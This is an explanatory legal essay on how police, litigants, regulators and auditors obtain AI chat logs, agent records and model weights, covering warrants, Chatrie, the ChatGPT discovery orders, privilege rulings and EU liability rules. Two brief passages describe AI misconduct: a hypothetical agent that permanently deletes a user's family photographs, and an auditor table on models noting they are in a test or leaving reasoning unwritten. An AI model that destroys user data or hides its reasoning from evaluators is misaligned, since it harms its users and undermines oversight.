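With a subpoena alone, investigators can get the customer's name and address, the times and lengths of sessions, the type of service, the IP address and the means of payment. They could learn that an account was active for nine minutes on the night of a theft, but not what its agent did. To get other non-content records, they need a court order based on specific facts showing that the records matter to the investigation. A list of the outside services an agent connected to might count as a non-content record, but the instructions it sent to those services seem to be contents. Police who want both would be wise to get a warrant.

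Prosecutors may not need the provider, because they could demand the Lyon log from the employer with a grand jury subpoena, as they routinely do for company emails. The employer could not invoke the privilege against self-incrimination, which protects only individuals. Prosecutors could also demand weights from a developer by subpoena or search warrant, since weights are not anyone's communications. The developer could object, as it might to a regulator, that test queries are enough.

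### The warrants to OpenAI and xAI

In September 2025, federal investigators in a child exploitation case got a warrant for the ChatGPT data of a suspect they knew only by an online username, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). The suspect had told an undercover agent about his conversations with ChatGPT, including a question about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek, and had shared the answer. The warrant identified him by such exchanges with ChatGPT and ordered OpenAI to disclose his name, IP addresses and session histories for April 2025.

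OpenAI responded to the warrant with a spreadsheet, and the government has arrested a suspect. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn considers the warrant properly limited because the unique question and long, unique answers were unlikely to match more than one account. But OpenAI evidently found an account from the text of a conversation, and could presumably also find every account whose user had typed a given text, even if there were thousands. OpenAI received only 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, but Pfefferkorn expects that number to rise.

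The FBI later served a warrant on xAI and obtained a suspect's prompts to Grok. The FBI already knew who he was, so this was an ordinary warrant for one person's account. The papers remain secret, and it isn't public whether the FBI relied on the Stored Communications Act. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or equivalent for user content. xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which leaves open whether a subpoena would be enough for a user's prompts.

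### *Chatrie v. United States*

The most important recent ruling on data held by a technology company is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000. Police had no suspect, but cameras showed him apparently using a phone. They got a geofence warrant, which required Google to search its users' location records for phones within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery.

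Google first gave officers an hour of location data on 19 users, without their names. The officers picked nine of them and received two hours of location data for each, including movements outside the circle. They then asked for the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie. Google's location service had recorded his phone's position about every two minutes.

The government argued that none of this was a search under the third-party doctrine, a 1970s rule that people lose constitutional privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business, such as cheques they hand to a bank. The justices held, six to three, that obtaining the location data was a search even though it covered only two hours. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that such data is very revealing and that users had not "truly shared" it with Google, because they did not want Google to see or use it in the ordinary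 sense. She compared it to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when they are stored on a company's servers.

The ruling leaves a lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held it invalid because officers chose whose data to examine more closely without going back to a judge. In dissent, Justice Alito argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location. He also pointed out that the evidence will probably remain admissible whatever the lower court decides, and the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. American courts generally admit evidence that officers gathered in good faith under a warrant later found defective.

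### Whether the ruling protects chats and agents

NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States*, a guide from the defence lawyers' association that litigated the case, argues that the same reasoning covers prompts, because they are at least as revealing as a location and people use chatbots in the ordinary course of using a phone. Best Lawyers adds that a prompt is often a whole paragraph disclosing someone's motives and state of mind, whereas a search query is a few words.

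A prosecutor would answer that *Chatrie* is about location. After the Supreme Court protected records of longer phone tracking in 2018, many lower courts read that decision narrowly, and they could do so again. A difference that matters more for AI is that Chatrie never wanted Google to do anything with his movements in particular, whereas someone who writes to a chatbot wants the provider's system to process every word. But that argument would also leave email unprotected, since an email provider's software has to process every message, and the majority treated email as private.

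Agents are a harder case than chatbots. The panel that Perkins Coie describes warned that a court might find no reasonable expectation of privacy in data handled by several layered agents or plug-ins, because so many companies may have access to it. For the Lyon booking, it seems sensible to consider each copy of the data separately. The provider's full log resembles a private document, but the railway received the passenger's name because it needed it, so its booking record looks more like the bank's cheques.

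Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Chatrie* for a different reason. He treated the location data as Chatrie's property, partly because Google called it "your information" and let him edit, export and delete it. This reasoning would suit agent memory well, since many services give users similar control over what an agent remembers.

### Warrants for everyone who typed a prompt

Under a reverse-prompt warrant, police ask a provider to identify everyone who entered a given prompt, without naming a suspect. In the OpenAI warrant, investigators also used a person's words to identify them, but they sought only one person. A warrant for every user who asked how to disable a certain alarm would also expose locksmiths, novelists and worried shop owners. With agents, police could also search by action, for example by asking for every account whose agent had paid a particular seller.

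EFF, a digital-rights group, says that such bulk demands often fail to describe what police will search, as the Constitution requires, and wants providers to fight them in court. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that a geofence warrant was an unlawful general warrant, meaning one that lets officials search at will. Owens (2026) argues that warrants for search terms can be valid if they are narrow enough in time, place and wording. Colorado's highest court recognises a privacy interest in a person's Google searches, but Pennsylvania's does not.

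In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court did not say how probable cause applies to a group. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) describes several possible tests. The strictest would require probable cause that everyone in the results committed the crime, which would rule out almost any reverse search. A looser test, which Justice Kavanaugh suggested at the hearing, would accept people who were probably suspects or witnesses. That test makes some sense for people near a bank during a robbery, but much less for a search of prompts, because someone who asks about alarms in another city hasn't witnessed the robbery.

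Whatever test the courts choose, they will mostly apply it after a search has found evidence. Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, points out that the challenge usually comes from a defendant the search produced evidence against, and the judge can't weigh the privacy of the other people it exposed. Google objected to about 3,000 geofence warrants that judges had already signed, and police did not pursue about 2,500 of them. This suggests that a provider willing to object can matter as much as the judge. It also supports the case for statutes such as Utah's, which restricts keyword warrants. Pell and Salgado propose a federal rule requiring a warrant for all contents, notice to users, and a way to exclude evidence police obtained unlawfully.

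### Emergencies and providers' own reports

Section 2702 of the U.S. Code (2018) allows a provider to give the police a conversation without a warrant if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The section does not oblige the provider to disclose the conversation, even if the police ask. A court may also excuse officers who searched without a warrant in a real emergency, an exception that *Chatrie* left intact.

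Providers also go to the police on their own initiative. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) recounts that OpenAI banned an account for violent content in June 2025, and that its user killed five students and an education assistant at a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. The user's second account had stayed active. OpenAI has said it considered telling the police when it banned the first account but did not see a credible or imminent plan. In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

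Requiring providers to report far more after such cases would be risky, because most people who write violent things to a chatbot never hurt anyone, and a wrong report can send armed officers to someone's door. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, lists an armed police call-out in Strasbourg among the recent episodes and finds that the criteria, volumes and error rates of these reports are almost entirely hidden from the public. Without that information, people outside the companies cannot judge whether the threshold for reporting is too high or too low.

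European law goes further in one respect, because Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to alert the authorities when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Whether a chatbot is a hosting service is unsettled, and providers do not have to monitor everyone's conversations to comply.

### An agent on the user's own computer

When an open-weight agent runs on a home computer, police have no provider to ask and must search the machine. Under *Riley v. California* (2014), American officers generally need a warrant to search even the phone of someone they have arrested. A warrant for the computer can cover the agent's memory, log, system prompt and weights. It does not automatically let officers use the computer to fetch more records from a provider's servers, so they should ask the judge for separate permission to do that.

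If the disk is encrypted, police may need the owner's help to read it. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, and American courts disagree about whether entering a passcode is testimony. The highest courts of Pennsylvania and Indiana have refused to compel suspects to enter one. Those of New Jersey and Illinois have allowed such orders where police could already show that the suspect knew the code, since entering it would then tell them nothing new. Federal appeals courts have also reached different results on whether police can force a suspect to unlock a device with a thumbprint, though the facts of the cases differed. Officers often avoid the problem by asking for the passcode. In a vandalism case that the Congressional Research Service describes, police said the suspect gave them his passcode and agreed to a search, and they found that he had asked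 ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields.

In Britain a person who defies a formal notice to unlock data can go to prison for up to two years, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. France also punishes refusal. A 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice generally requires police to get approval from a court or an independent authority before they try to get into a phone, except in urgent cases.

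### Intelligence agencies

Section 702 of America's Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies make communications providers hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general procedures each year but not the individual targets. Pervaiz (2026) explains that the Stored Communications Act's definitions of a provider help determine who must comply. The argument that the government needs a warrant for an American's prompts relies on AI companies being providers under that Act. If they are, the government can probably also order them to supply a European's prompts without a warrant.

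The FBI can also use a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval, to get basic facts such as a customer's name and length of service, but not contents. British agencies need a warrant approved by both a minister and a judicial commissioner to intercept a named person's communications or hack an agent's host computer.

### Demands across borders

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which introduced the European Preservation Order in August 2026, also lets an authority in one member state send a European Production Order directly to a provider's representative in another. The provider has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency, and risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover if it doesn't. A prosecutor can order basic subscriber data for any crime. A judge must approve an order for contents, and the crime must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three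 years. If the suspect or the crime has little connection with the country that issued the order, the provider's host country receives a copy and can refuse on limited grounds, such as a manifest breach of fundamental rights.

The regulation covers services that store data for users only if storage is a defining part of the service. An agent with a permanent memory meets that test more easily than one that retains nothing between sessions. For a business agent, police must normally send the order to the controller, which for the Lyon booking is the employer. They may send it directly to the company that hosts the data if they can't identify the controller or if contacting the controller might harm the investigation.

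Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American warrant can require a provider subject to American jurisdiction to produce data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, however, a foreign court's order is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, though a transfer may still be lawful on another ground in the GDPR. A provider that receives an American warrant for a French user's log could therefore break one law by obeying the other.

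The CLOUD Act gives the provider 14 days to ask a judge to cancel or narrow the warrant, but only if the user is a foreigner living abroad and the warrant conflicts with the law of a country that has a suitable agreement with the United States. Britain has had such an agreement since 2022. The EU opened talks on one in 2019. Without one, a provider has to rely on the courts' general practice of weighing foreign interests.

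A European Production Order for a log held in California might put an American provider in breach of American law, because the Stored Communications Act generally forbids such providers to give the contents of communications to a foreign government without an agreement. The provider can object under the EU regulation, and a court in the country that issued the order then weighs the two laws. Britain has an agreement with the United States, so its police can order contents directly from an American provider, provided they are not targeting Americans or people in the United States.

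### Records the provider cannot read

All these powers depend on the provider being able to read what it holds. On 13 May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in which, according to Christakis, the company can't read a user's conversation with its Meta AI assistant. A year earlier, Meta had published a design for such a system, called Private Processing, which uses sealed hardware.

1. A processor in Meta's data centre encrypts part of its memory with a key that never leaves the chip. Other software on the server, including the operator's, sees only scrambled data.
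2. The chip computes a hash of the program running in the sealed part and signs it, which proves which program is there.
3. The user's phone checks the signature and compares the hash with a public list of versions that outside researchers can examine.
4. If they match, the phone encrypts the message so that only the sealed program can read it.
5. The model answers inside the sealed part, and the program sends back an encrypted reply and discards the conversation.

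Police with a warrant might then learn that someone used the service, but they would have to look for the conversation on the user's phone. But in October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack, TEE.fail, that extracts secret keys from several such chips using equipment that costs less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server. Meta has that access to its own servers, so users still have to trust it not to extract the keys. Sealing the model would also not hide an agent's actions, since the railway would still have a record of the booking.

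Police want companies to keep the ability to access users' data when a judge approves. In April 2024, Europe's police chiefs jointly warned that encryption was stopping companies from responding to lawful requests. Officers can hack a suspect's phone instead, but that is slow, expensive and often impossible. Their argument is stronger for AI because someone who plans an attack with a chatbot may have no accomplices who may report it. The AI provider also runs one side of the conversation, unlike a messaging company.

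Security engineers reply that nobody knows how to build access that only honest police can use. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson et al., 2015) argued that built-in access makes systems more complex, creates keys that attackers will try to steal, and invites every other government to demand the same. Chinese hackers later broke into the systems American phone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps, which bore out the warning. To build access into a sealed AI service, the company would have to run a program that copies conversations out, and either list it publicly or make users' phones accept an unlisted program. If phones accepted unlisted programs, users could no longer rely on the phone's check that the service runs only listed ones. The engineers have the better argument on built-in access, and police could still search a particular suspect's device with a warrant without it.

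Christakis also worries that a provider that cannot see a conversation cannot step in to prevent harm, and sealed hardware does not solve this problem. OpenAI could ban the Tumbler Ridge account only because it could detect what the user wrote. A model inside sealed hardware can still refuse to help or suggest a crisis line, because it processes the message there. A program running beside the model could also alert a human when it detects a specific threat. But the provider could then see some conversations, and users would have to trust that the rules for an alert stay narrow.

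Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British Home Secretary can secretly order a communications company to maintain the ability to remove encryption it has applied, if a judicial commissioner approves. The Act defines such companies broadly enough that it probably covers many AI providers. A 2024 amendment also lets the government require advance notice of changes that would reduce its access, which could include the launch of a sealed mode. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users after reports of an order to maintain access. That August, the American director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped its demand, but in October the Financial Times reported that the government had issued a new one limited to British users.

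The EU itself has no comparable power, though some member states do. In June 2025 the European Commission published a plan for lawful access to data, in which it promised a technology roadmap on encryption in 2026 and better decryption tools for Europol, the EU's police agency, from 2030. In November 2025 member states' governments agreed to drop mandatory scanning of private messages from their position on a proposed law against child abuse material. Neither step requires a provider to build a way into a sealed AI service.

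## Disclosure to the other side in a lawsuit

In the United States, someone suing a company can use discovery to make it hand over an agent's records before trial, including those that hurt its case. Private litigants have no warrants and cannot send inspectors, but discovery has already produced more chat logs than any regulator or police force is known to have obtained.

### Relevance and proportionality

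Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires that the records be relevant to a claim or defence and that the request be proportional to the needs of the case. Judges consider how much is at stake, which side has the information, what each side can afford, how much the records would help to resolve the dispute, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. Judges usually treat the privacy of people outside the lawsuit as part of the burden, although the rule doesn't list it.

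Suppose the client sues the employer in an American court because its employee arrived in Lyon on the wrong day. The log of that booking is plainly relevant and costs little to produce, and so is any memory file the agent opened. Six months of every employee's bookings would be out of proportion, unless the client claimed that the agent regularly got dates wrong. The client would have trouble justifying a demand for the weights, which cannot show what date the agent read. (When code or weights do matter, courts usually confine the other side to a supervised review.)

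A party must produce records in its "possession, custody, or control". If the employer's contract lets it retrieve the log from Anthropic, the employer can't refuse to produce the log on the ground that it is on Anthropic's servers.

A subpoena to the provider is less likely to work. If the Stored Communications Act covers AI providers, they cannot lawfully disclose the contents of a conversation in response to a civil subpoena, because courts have found no exception in the Act for private lawsuits. The litigant would have to seek the conversation from the account holder instead. If the account holder is a party, a judge can order her to download the chats and produce them.

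### The 20 million ChatGPT chats

The copyright lawsuits against OpenAI tested these rules on a far larger scale. The New York Times and other publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. OpenAI had tens of billions of chats, but it compresses them for long-term storage and can't search them for a phrase without first decompressing them, according to its brief of 10 December (OpenAI, 2025). The two sides agreed to use a sample. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion chats in May 2025 and asked the court for 120 million in July, before accepting OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

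The sample had to be large because the copying was rare. The publishers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats would relate to their articles, or between 200 and 1,200 chats out of 20 million. A sample of 100,000 might have contained only one such chat.

In October OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. The publishers wanted all 20 million and accused the company of breaking an agreement that OpenAI denied making. Magistrate Judge Wang sided with the publishers in an order dated 7 November and on 3 December refused to reconsider. The next day she told OpenAI to give the same chats to a group of authors who were also suing it.

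OpenAI asked Judge Stein to overturn her orders. Its de-identification software removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, but the company argued that a chat can still be private without them, for example if it describes someone's immigration problems or a secret trading strategy. It also pointed out that in 2006 AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them.

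OpenAI also complained of a double standard, because Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its staff's chats with OpenAI's models. The Times had said that handing them over would expose its reporting. ChatGPT's users were not parties to the lawsuit and had no chance to object.

OpenAI's main precedent was *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which a federal appeals court overturned an order to give the SEC thousands of wiretapped conversations. The trial judge had not limited the order to relevant calls. The appeals court also said that a protective order, which restricts who may see evidence and what they may do with it, was not enough, because the other side would still hear the calls.

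OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample for keywords and for runs of words that matched the publishers' articles, and to give the publishers the chats it found. It would sort the remaining chats by type, using programs called classifiers, so that the publishers could study how people use ChatGPT without reading those chats.

Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. He agreed that chats unrelated to the publishers' articles could still be relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defence relies partly on the many other things people do with ChatGPT. On privacy, he accepted three safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the de-identification, and a protective order already in place. Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that he distinguished *Rajaratnam* because it concerned secret recordings that may have been illegal, whereas ChatGPT's users had voluntarily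 given their chats to OpenAI. He also found no authority requiring Wang to choose the least burdensome method.

Stein could overturn Wang's rulings only if she had made a clear error or misapplied the law. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his conclusion that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Because he did not decide the question afresh, another judge could accept a proposal like OpenAI's in a similar case.

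The point about voluntary disclosure seems weak, because people who ask ChatGPT about a divorce have chosen to tell OpenAI's computers, but hardly the Times's lawyers. OpenAI's control over the search is a better argument against its proposal. As Data Privacy and Security Insider observes, a company that runs the search also controls the tools and decides what counts as a match, so its opponent may be unable to check what the search missed. But federal judges can appoint a neutral expert, who could have run the search and given both sides a random sample of the unmatched chats to check for errors. The publishers' lawyers might then have read thousands of strangers' chats instead of having access to 20 million.

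OpenAI has since complied. It says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that its access controls are designed to stop the Times from copying or printing data that isn't directly relevant.

In their July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs complain that OpenAI's de-identification redacted the chats so heavily that they were unusable. They also allege that an OpenAI witness contradicted what the company had told the court about its ability to search its data. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to instruct the jury that the logs show substantial copying. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and an attempt to invade users' privacy, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

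### Another 88 million chats

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more chats, bringing the total to 108 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these chats date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. They are therefore better evidence of how the model behaved without that filter, and a sample of later chats could not replace them.

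Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe the chats as anonymous and "recently discovered". Judge Wang left the privacy safeguards to a confidential settlement conference later that week, so the people who wrote the chats could not know what protection the two sides were negotiating for them.

Companies that build agents on OpenAI's models have had more protection so far than consumers. The November order covered consumer chats. In May 2025, Wang had told the parties to rely on classifiers and other information that doesn't reveal content for logs from the API, which a company's own agent would use. This difference is hard to justify, since a company's logs may record travel bookings while a person's chats may include questions about her health.

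### The Tumbler Ridge chats

What the parties exchange in discovery normally stays between them. It can become public once someone files it with the court, because American law presumes that anyone may read court records. A party that wants to keep an important filing secret must give the judge compelling reasons.

OpenAI tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, which are in the case files of lawsuits over the shooting, sealed. Victims, their families and the government of British Columbia are suing the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. On 3 December 2026 Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, refused to keep the conversations sealed and ordered their release on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

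OpenAI, which had to justify the secrecy, had relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, but Corley found that it had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She did not rule that the Act doesn't apply, so a provider that explains more fully how its service fits the Act's definitions could try the argument again. Other judges don't have to follow her. OpenAI had not used the argument in its December 2025 brief against producing the 20 million chats.

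If more judges took Corley's view, providers would lose their simplest reason for refusing civil subpoenas. A litigant could then ask OpenAI directly for a non-party's chats, and OpenAI would have to argue about relevance and burden instead.

The company's other arguments also failed. It pointed to a continuing Canadian police investigation, but the police had not asked for secrecy. It also cited British Columbia's privacy law, but the province opposed sealing. Corley noted that no person or body there had asserted a privacy interest in more than a month. That is good evidence of what the province wants, but weaker evidence of what any private people mentioned in the chats want, since they may not know they are mentioned.

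Corley allowed narrow redactions, mainly of material that could help someone commit another attack, and gave the parties 14 days to discuss how to file it under seal. She rejected the plaintiffs' request for a further redaction because ChatGPT's responses to the user are a central issue in the case.

### *Heppner* and *Warner*

Some relevant records are protected from disclosure. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and the work-product rule covers material that someone prepares for a lawsuit. On 10 February 2026, two federal judges ruled on whether these protections covered users' chats with AI, and only one user was allowed to keep her chats private.

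Bradley Heppner, a financier facing fraud charges, used Claude to work out possible defences after learning he was under investigation. The FBI seized the resulting documents in a search. His lawyers argued that he had put information they had given him into the chats and later sent them the results.

In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff held that documents Heppner had made using Claude were not privileged, in part because Claude is not a lawyer. Anthropic's privacy policy also allowed the company to collect users' chats and disclose them to others, including government authorities, so in Rakoff's view Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality. His lawyers had not told him to use Claude, and sending them the documents afterward did not make the documents privileged. The work-product rule did not protect the documents either, because Heppner had acted on his own initiative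 and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy when he made them.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Sohyon Warner represented herself and used ChatGPT to prepare her case. Gilbarco demanded everything about her use of AI. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti denied the demand because the work-product rule in civil cases protects what a party prepares herself. Warner could lose that protection by showing the material to her opponent or by sharing it in a way that made it likely to reach her opponent. Typing it into ChatGPT did neither, since Patti regarded ChatGPT as a tool and not as a person she had confided in.

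The facts explain much of the difference. Warner was representing herself, while Heppner had lawyers but worked without them. The two judges also disagreed about what it means to type something into a company's AI service, and Patti's view seems closer to how people use one. Email providers' policies also allow disclosure to the authorities, yet few people would say that a client gives up privilege by writing to her lawyer through Gmail. *Chatrie*, decided four months later, concerned police searches rather than privilege, but the Supreme Court's remark that users had not "truly shared" their location with Google makes Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality harder to defend.

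English law might produce a similar split. In *Prudential* (2013), the UK Supreme Court refused to extend the privilege for legal advice to accountants who advise on tax law, and left any extension to Parliament. That privilege is therefore unlikely to cover advice from a chatbot. But a separate English privilege covers confidential communications made mainly for litigation, and it might protect someone in Warner's position.

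### When a lawyer directs the agent

Rakoff suggested that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as a lawyer's assistant, like the accountant in *United States v. Kovel* (1961) who helped a lawyer understand a client's affairs. Companies might be able to claim privilege on this basis, but judges have not yet settled how far it extends to agents.

After the client's angry letter, the employer's lawyer might ask an engineer to have an agent reconstruct the Lyon booking. The employer would have a good claim to protect the engineer's prompts and the agent's report if the lawyer gave the instruction in writing, the purpose was to prepare for the lawsuit, and the provider's terms promised confidentiality. The claim would be much weaker if an employee had asked the same agent the same questions out of curiosity.

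The log of the original booking isn't protected in either case, because the travel agent made it in the ordinary course of business, before anyone expected a dispute. The employer can't make it privileged by giving it to a lawyer. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts either, so an employee who knows that the agent misread the date must say so if the other side questions them about it under oath.

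An agent's memory creates a risk that lawyers' ordinary assistants don't. Suppose the agent saves a note that the company's lawyer thinks the company is liable. If a colleague later asks the same agent to book a hotel, the agent may open the note and copy it into an ordinary log that the other side can demand. The lawyer should therefore use a separate agent that starts with an empty memory, and the agent that books travel should have no access to that memory. The company can also ask a federal judge for an order under Rule 502(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which would let it produce a privileged record in the case without losing the privilege.

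Even when work product protection applies, a court can order a party to produce factual material if the opponent has a substantial need for it and can't get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. If the employer has lost the original log and the only reconstruction is in the lawyer's file, the client would have a strong case for seeing the factual parts.

### The proposed AI privilege

Altman wants broader protection that applies even when no lawyer is involved. In June 2025, during the dispute over deleted chats, he called for an "AI privilege" and compared talking to an AI to talking to a lawyer or a doctor. The historian Nils Gilman argued for a similar protection in a New York Times essay that November.

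The case for a privilege covering conversations with AI rests mostly on people who can't afford a professional. Someone who asks a lawyer whether he broke the law can keep the answer from his opponent, but someone who can only afford to ask a chatbot may have to disclose it. Congress could create the privilege by statute, but federal judges can also recognise new ones. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Supreme Court did so for psychotherapy, reasoning that patients won't speak openly if they fear disclosure. It also relied on the fact that every state already protected such conversations in some form, and there is no comparable agreement about AI.

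Ira Robbins, a law professor, opposed a privilege for conversations with AI in *Against an AI Privilege* (2025). He argued that existing privileges protect relationships with people who owe the client professional duties, whereas a chatbot has no professional licence that could be revoked. Limiting the privilege to services whose providers accept strict duties of confidentiality might answer this objection.

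The privilege could also shield the provider, which is a harder problem. When someone sues OpenAI over what ChatGPT told a user, the chats are the main evidence of what the product did. Suzanne Adams's estate says that OpenAI declined to provide her son's full history. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the province and other plaintiffs wanted the chats published, and OpenAI resisted, citing privacy. With a broad privilege, OpenAI might have been able to withhold the chats from these plaintiffs altogether.

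Giving the privilege only to the user would solve part of this. But Adams's estate would still have needed permission from her son's estate, so the law would also need an exception for lawsuits about the provider's own conduct. Clients who sue their lawyers for malpractice already give up privilege over the advice in dispute, though in a lawsuit against a provider the person suing may not be the user. A privilege with these limits would be worth having because it would stop a spouse or an employer from trawling through someone's chats about her health, while leaving providers answerable for their products' output. The privilege should not cover an agent's payments and bookings, because they are actions, not requests for advice.

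### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

Most European countries have nothing like American discovery. A German judge can order a party to produce a particular document that one side has referred to, but won't let the other side search that party's files. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, but withdrew it in 2025.

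The new Product Liability Directive fills some of the gap. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if the developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

Suppose a woman uses a commercial AI agent at home to tidy her files, and she sues after it permanently deletes her family photographs.

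1. She sues the agent's manufacturer and presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a message in which the agent reported deleting the folder.
2. At her request, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it has. Article 9 limits this to what is necessary and proportionate, and requires the court to consider trade secrets and the interests of third parties. The log of that session would be an obvious candidate. Other customers' logs would need more justification.
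3. The court can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that she can understand, if the cost and effort are proportionate. A file of unexplained codes might not be enough.
4. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the agent was defective. The manufacturer can try to prove that it wasn't.

She must still prove that she lost the photographs and that the defect caused the loss. The court will presume the causal link if the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect. If she has the manufacturer's evidence but the system is so complex that proving her case is still excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided she shows that what it presumes is likely. This could matter a great deal with AI, since even a complete log may not show why the model deleted a folder.

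The court can also order her to produce evidence that the manufacturer shows it needs to answer the claim. That evidence could include her instructions to the agent, which may be on her own computer.

A manufacturer that deletes its logs after 30 days could argue that it has no evidence to disclose, so the presumption for refusing disclosure shouldn't apply. The directive refers to evidence at the defendant's disposal, which supports that argument. The woman would then have to rely on the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove. She would do better to ask for the log to be kept as soon as she notices the loss.

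The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. Only individuals can claim under it, and it does not cover purely financial loss, so neither the client in the Lyon dispute nor a company whose agent had paid the wrong supplier could use it. Its disclosure rules also bind only the parties to the lawsuit, so if the manufacturer built its agent on another company's model, the woman may also need to sue the model's developer, as the maker of a defective component.

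The old rules will continue to apply to products that were on the market before 9 December. Agents change often, though, and under the directive's recitals a substantially modified product counts as new from the date of the modification, even if the modification was a software update. Manufacturers and claimants will probably argue about which updates are substantial. The directive does not bind Britain, but in English civil cases a court can order each side to disclose documents that harm its own case, whether or not the claim concerns a defective product.

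A European litigant whose own courts won't order disclosure can also ask an American federal court. Under 28 U.S.C. 1782, the court can order a person or company in its district to produce evidence for a foreign lawsuit. A German customer of OpenAI or Anthropic in a dispute with her employer could ask a court in San Francisco for records the provider holds there. The judge may refuse, and the provider could invoke the Stored Communications Act against a request for the contents of someone else's chats.

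## Access for outside safety auditors and researchers

An outside safety auditor has no subpoena power or right to discovery, so she may normally inspect only what a contract with the holder allows, and only until that contract ends. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers who open non-public information to assessors typically do so on individually negotiated terms that outsiders rarely see. The developer can then influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor may publish. The auditors the White House wants frontier developers to hire by 31 December will be in the same position, because no statute sets their terms.

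The independent experts who may evaluate a model under Article 92 of the AI Act can get much deeper access, but they act for the European Commission. The Commission can choose them from a standing list or appoint members of its scientific panel directly. Experts must declare their interests and keep business secrets confidential, and the Commission can end the appointment of anyone who fails to protect those secrets. They can't use the role to collect material for their own research.

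Europe gives researchers one right of their own, under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can get data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU. That might help someone studying an AI assistant built into a large social network, but it wouldn't give access to the logs of an AI agent that an employer uses to book travel.

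### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can find | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | The system's answers to her inputs, sometimes with safety filters off | Dangerous abilities and errors that her tests bring out | Behaviour her tests don't trigger; the cause of an error |
| Reasoning and logs | The model's written reasoning; records of tests or real use | Whether the model remarked that it was in a test; how often real users meet an error | Reasons the model didn't write down; events nobody logged |
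| Weights and internals (white-box) | The weights and the model's internal calculations at each step | Hidden behaviour; signs of reasoning that the model didn't write down | What the company knew; how customers use the system |
| Company documents and staff | Internal test results, incident reports, records of decisions, interviews | Whether the company follows its own rules | Well-planned concealment |

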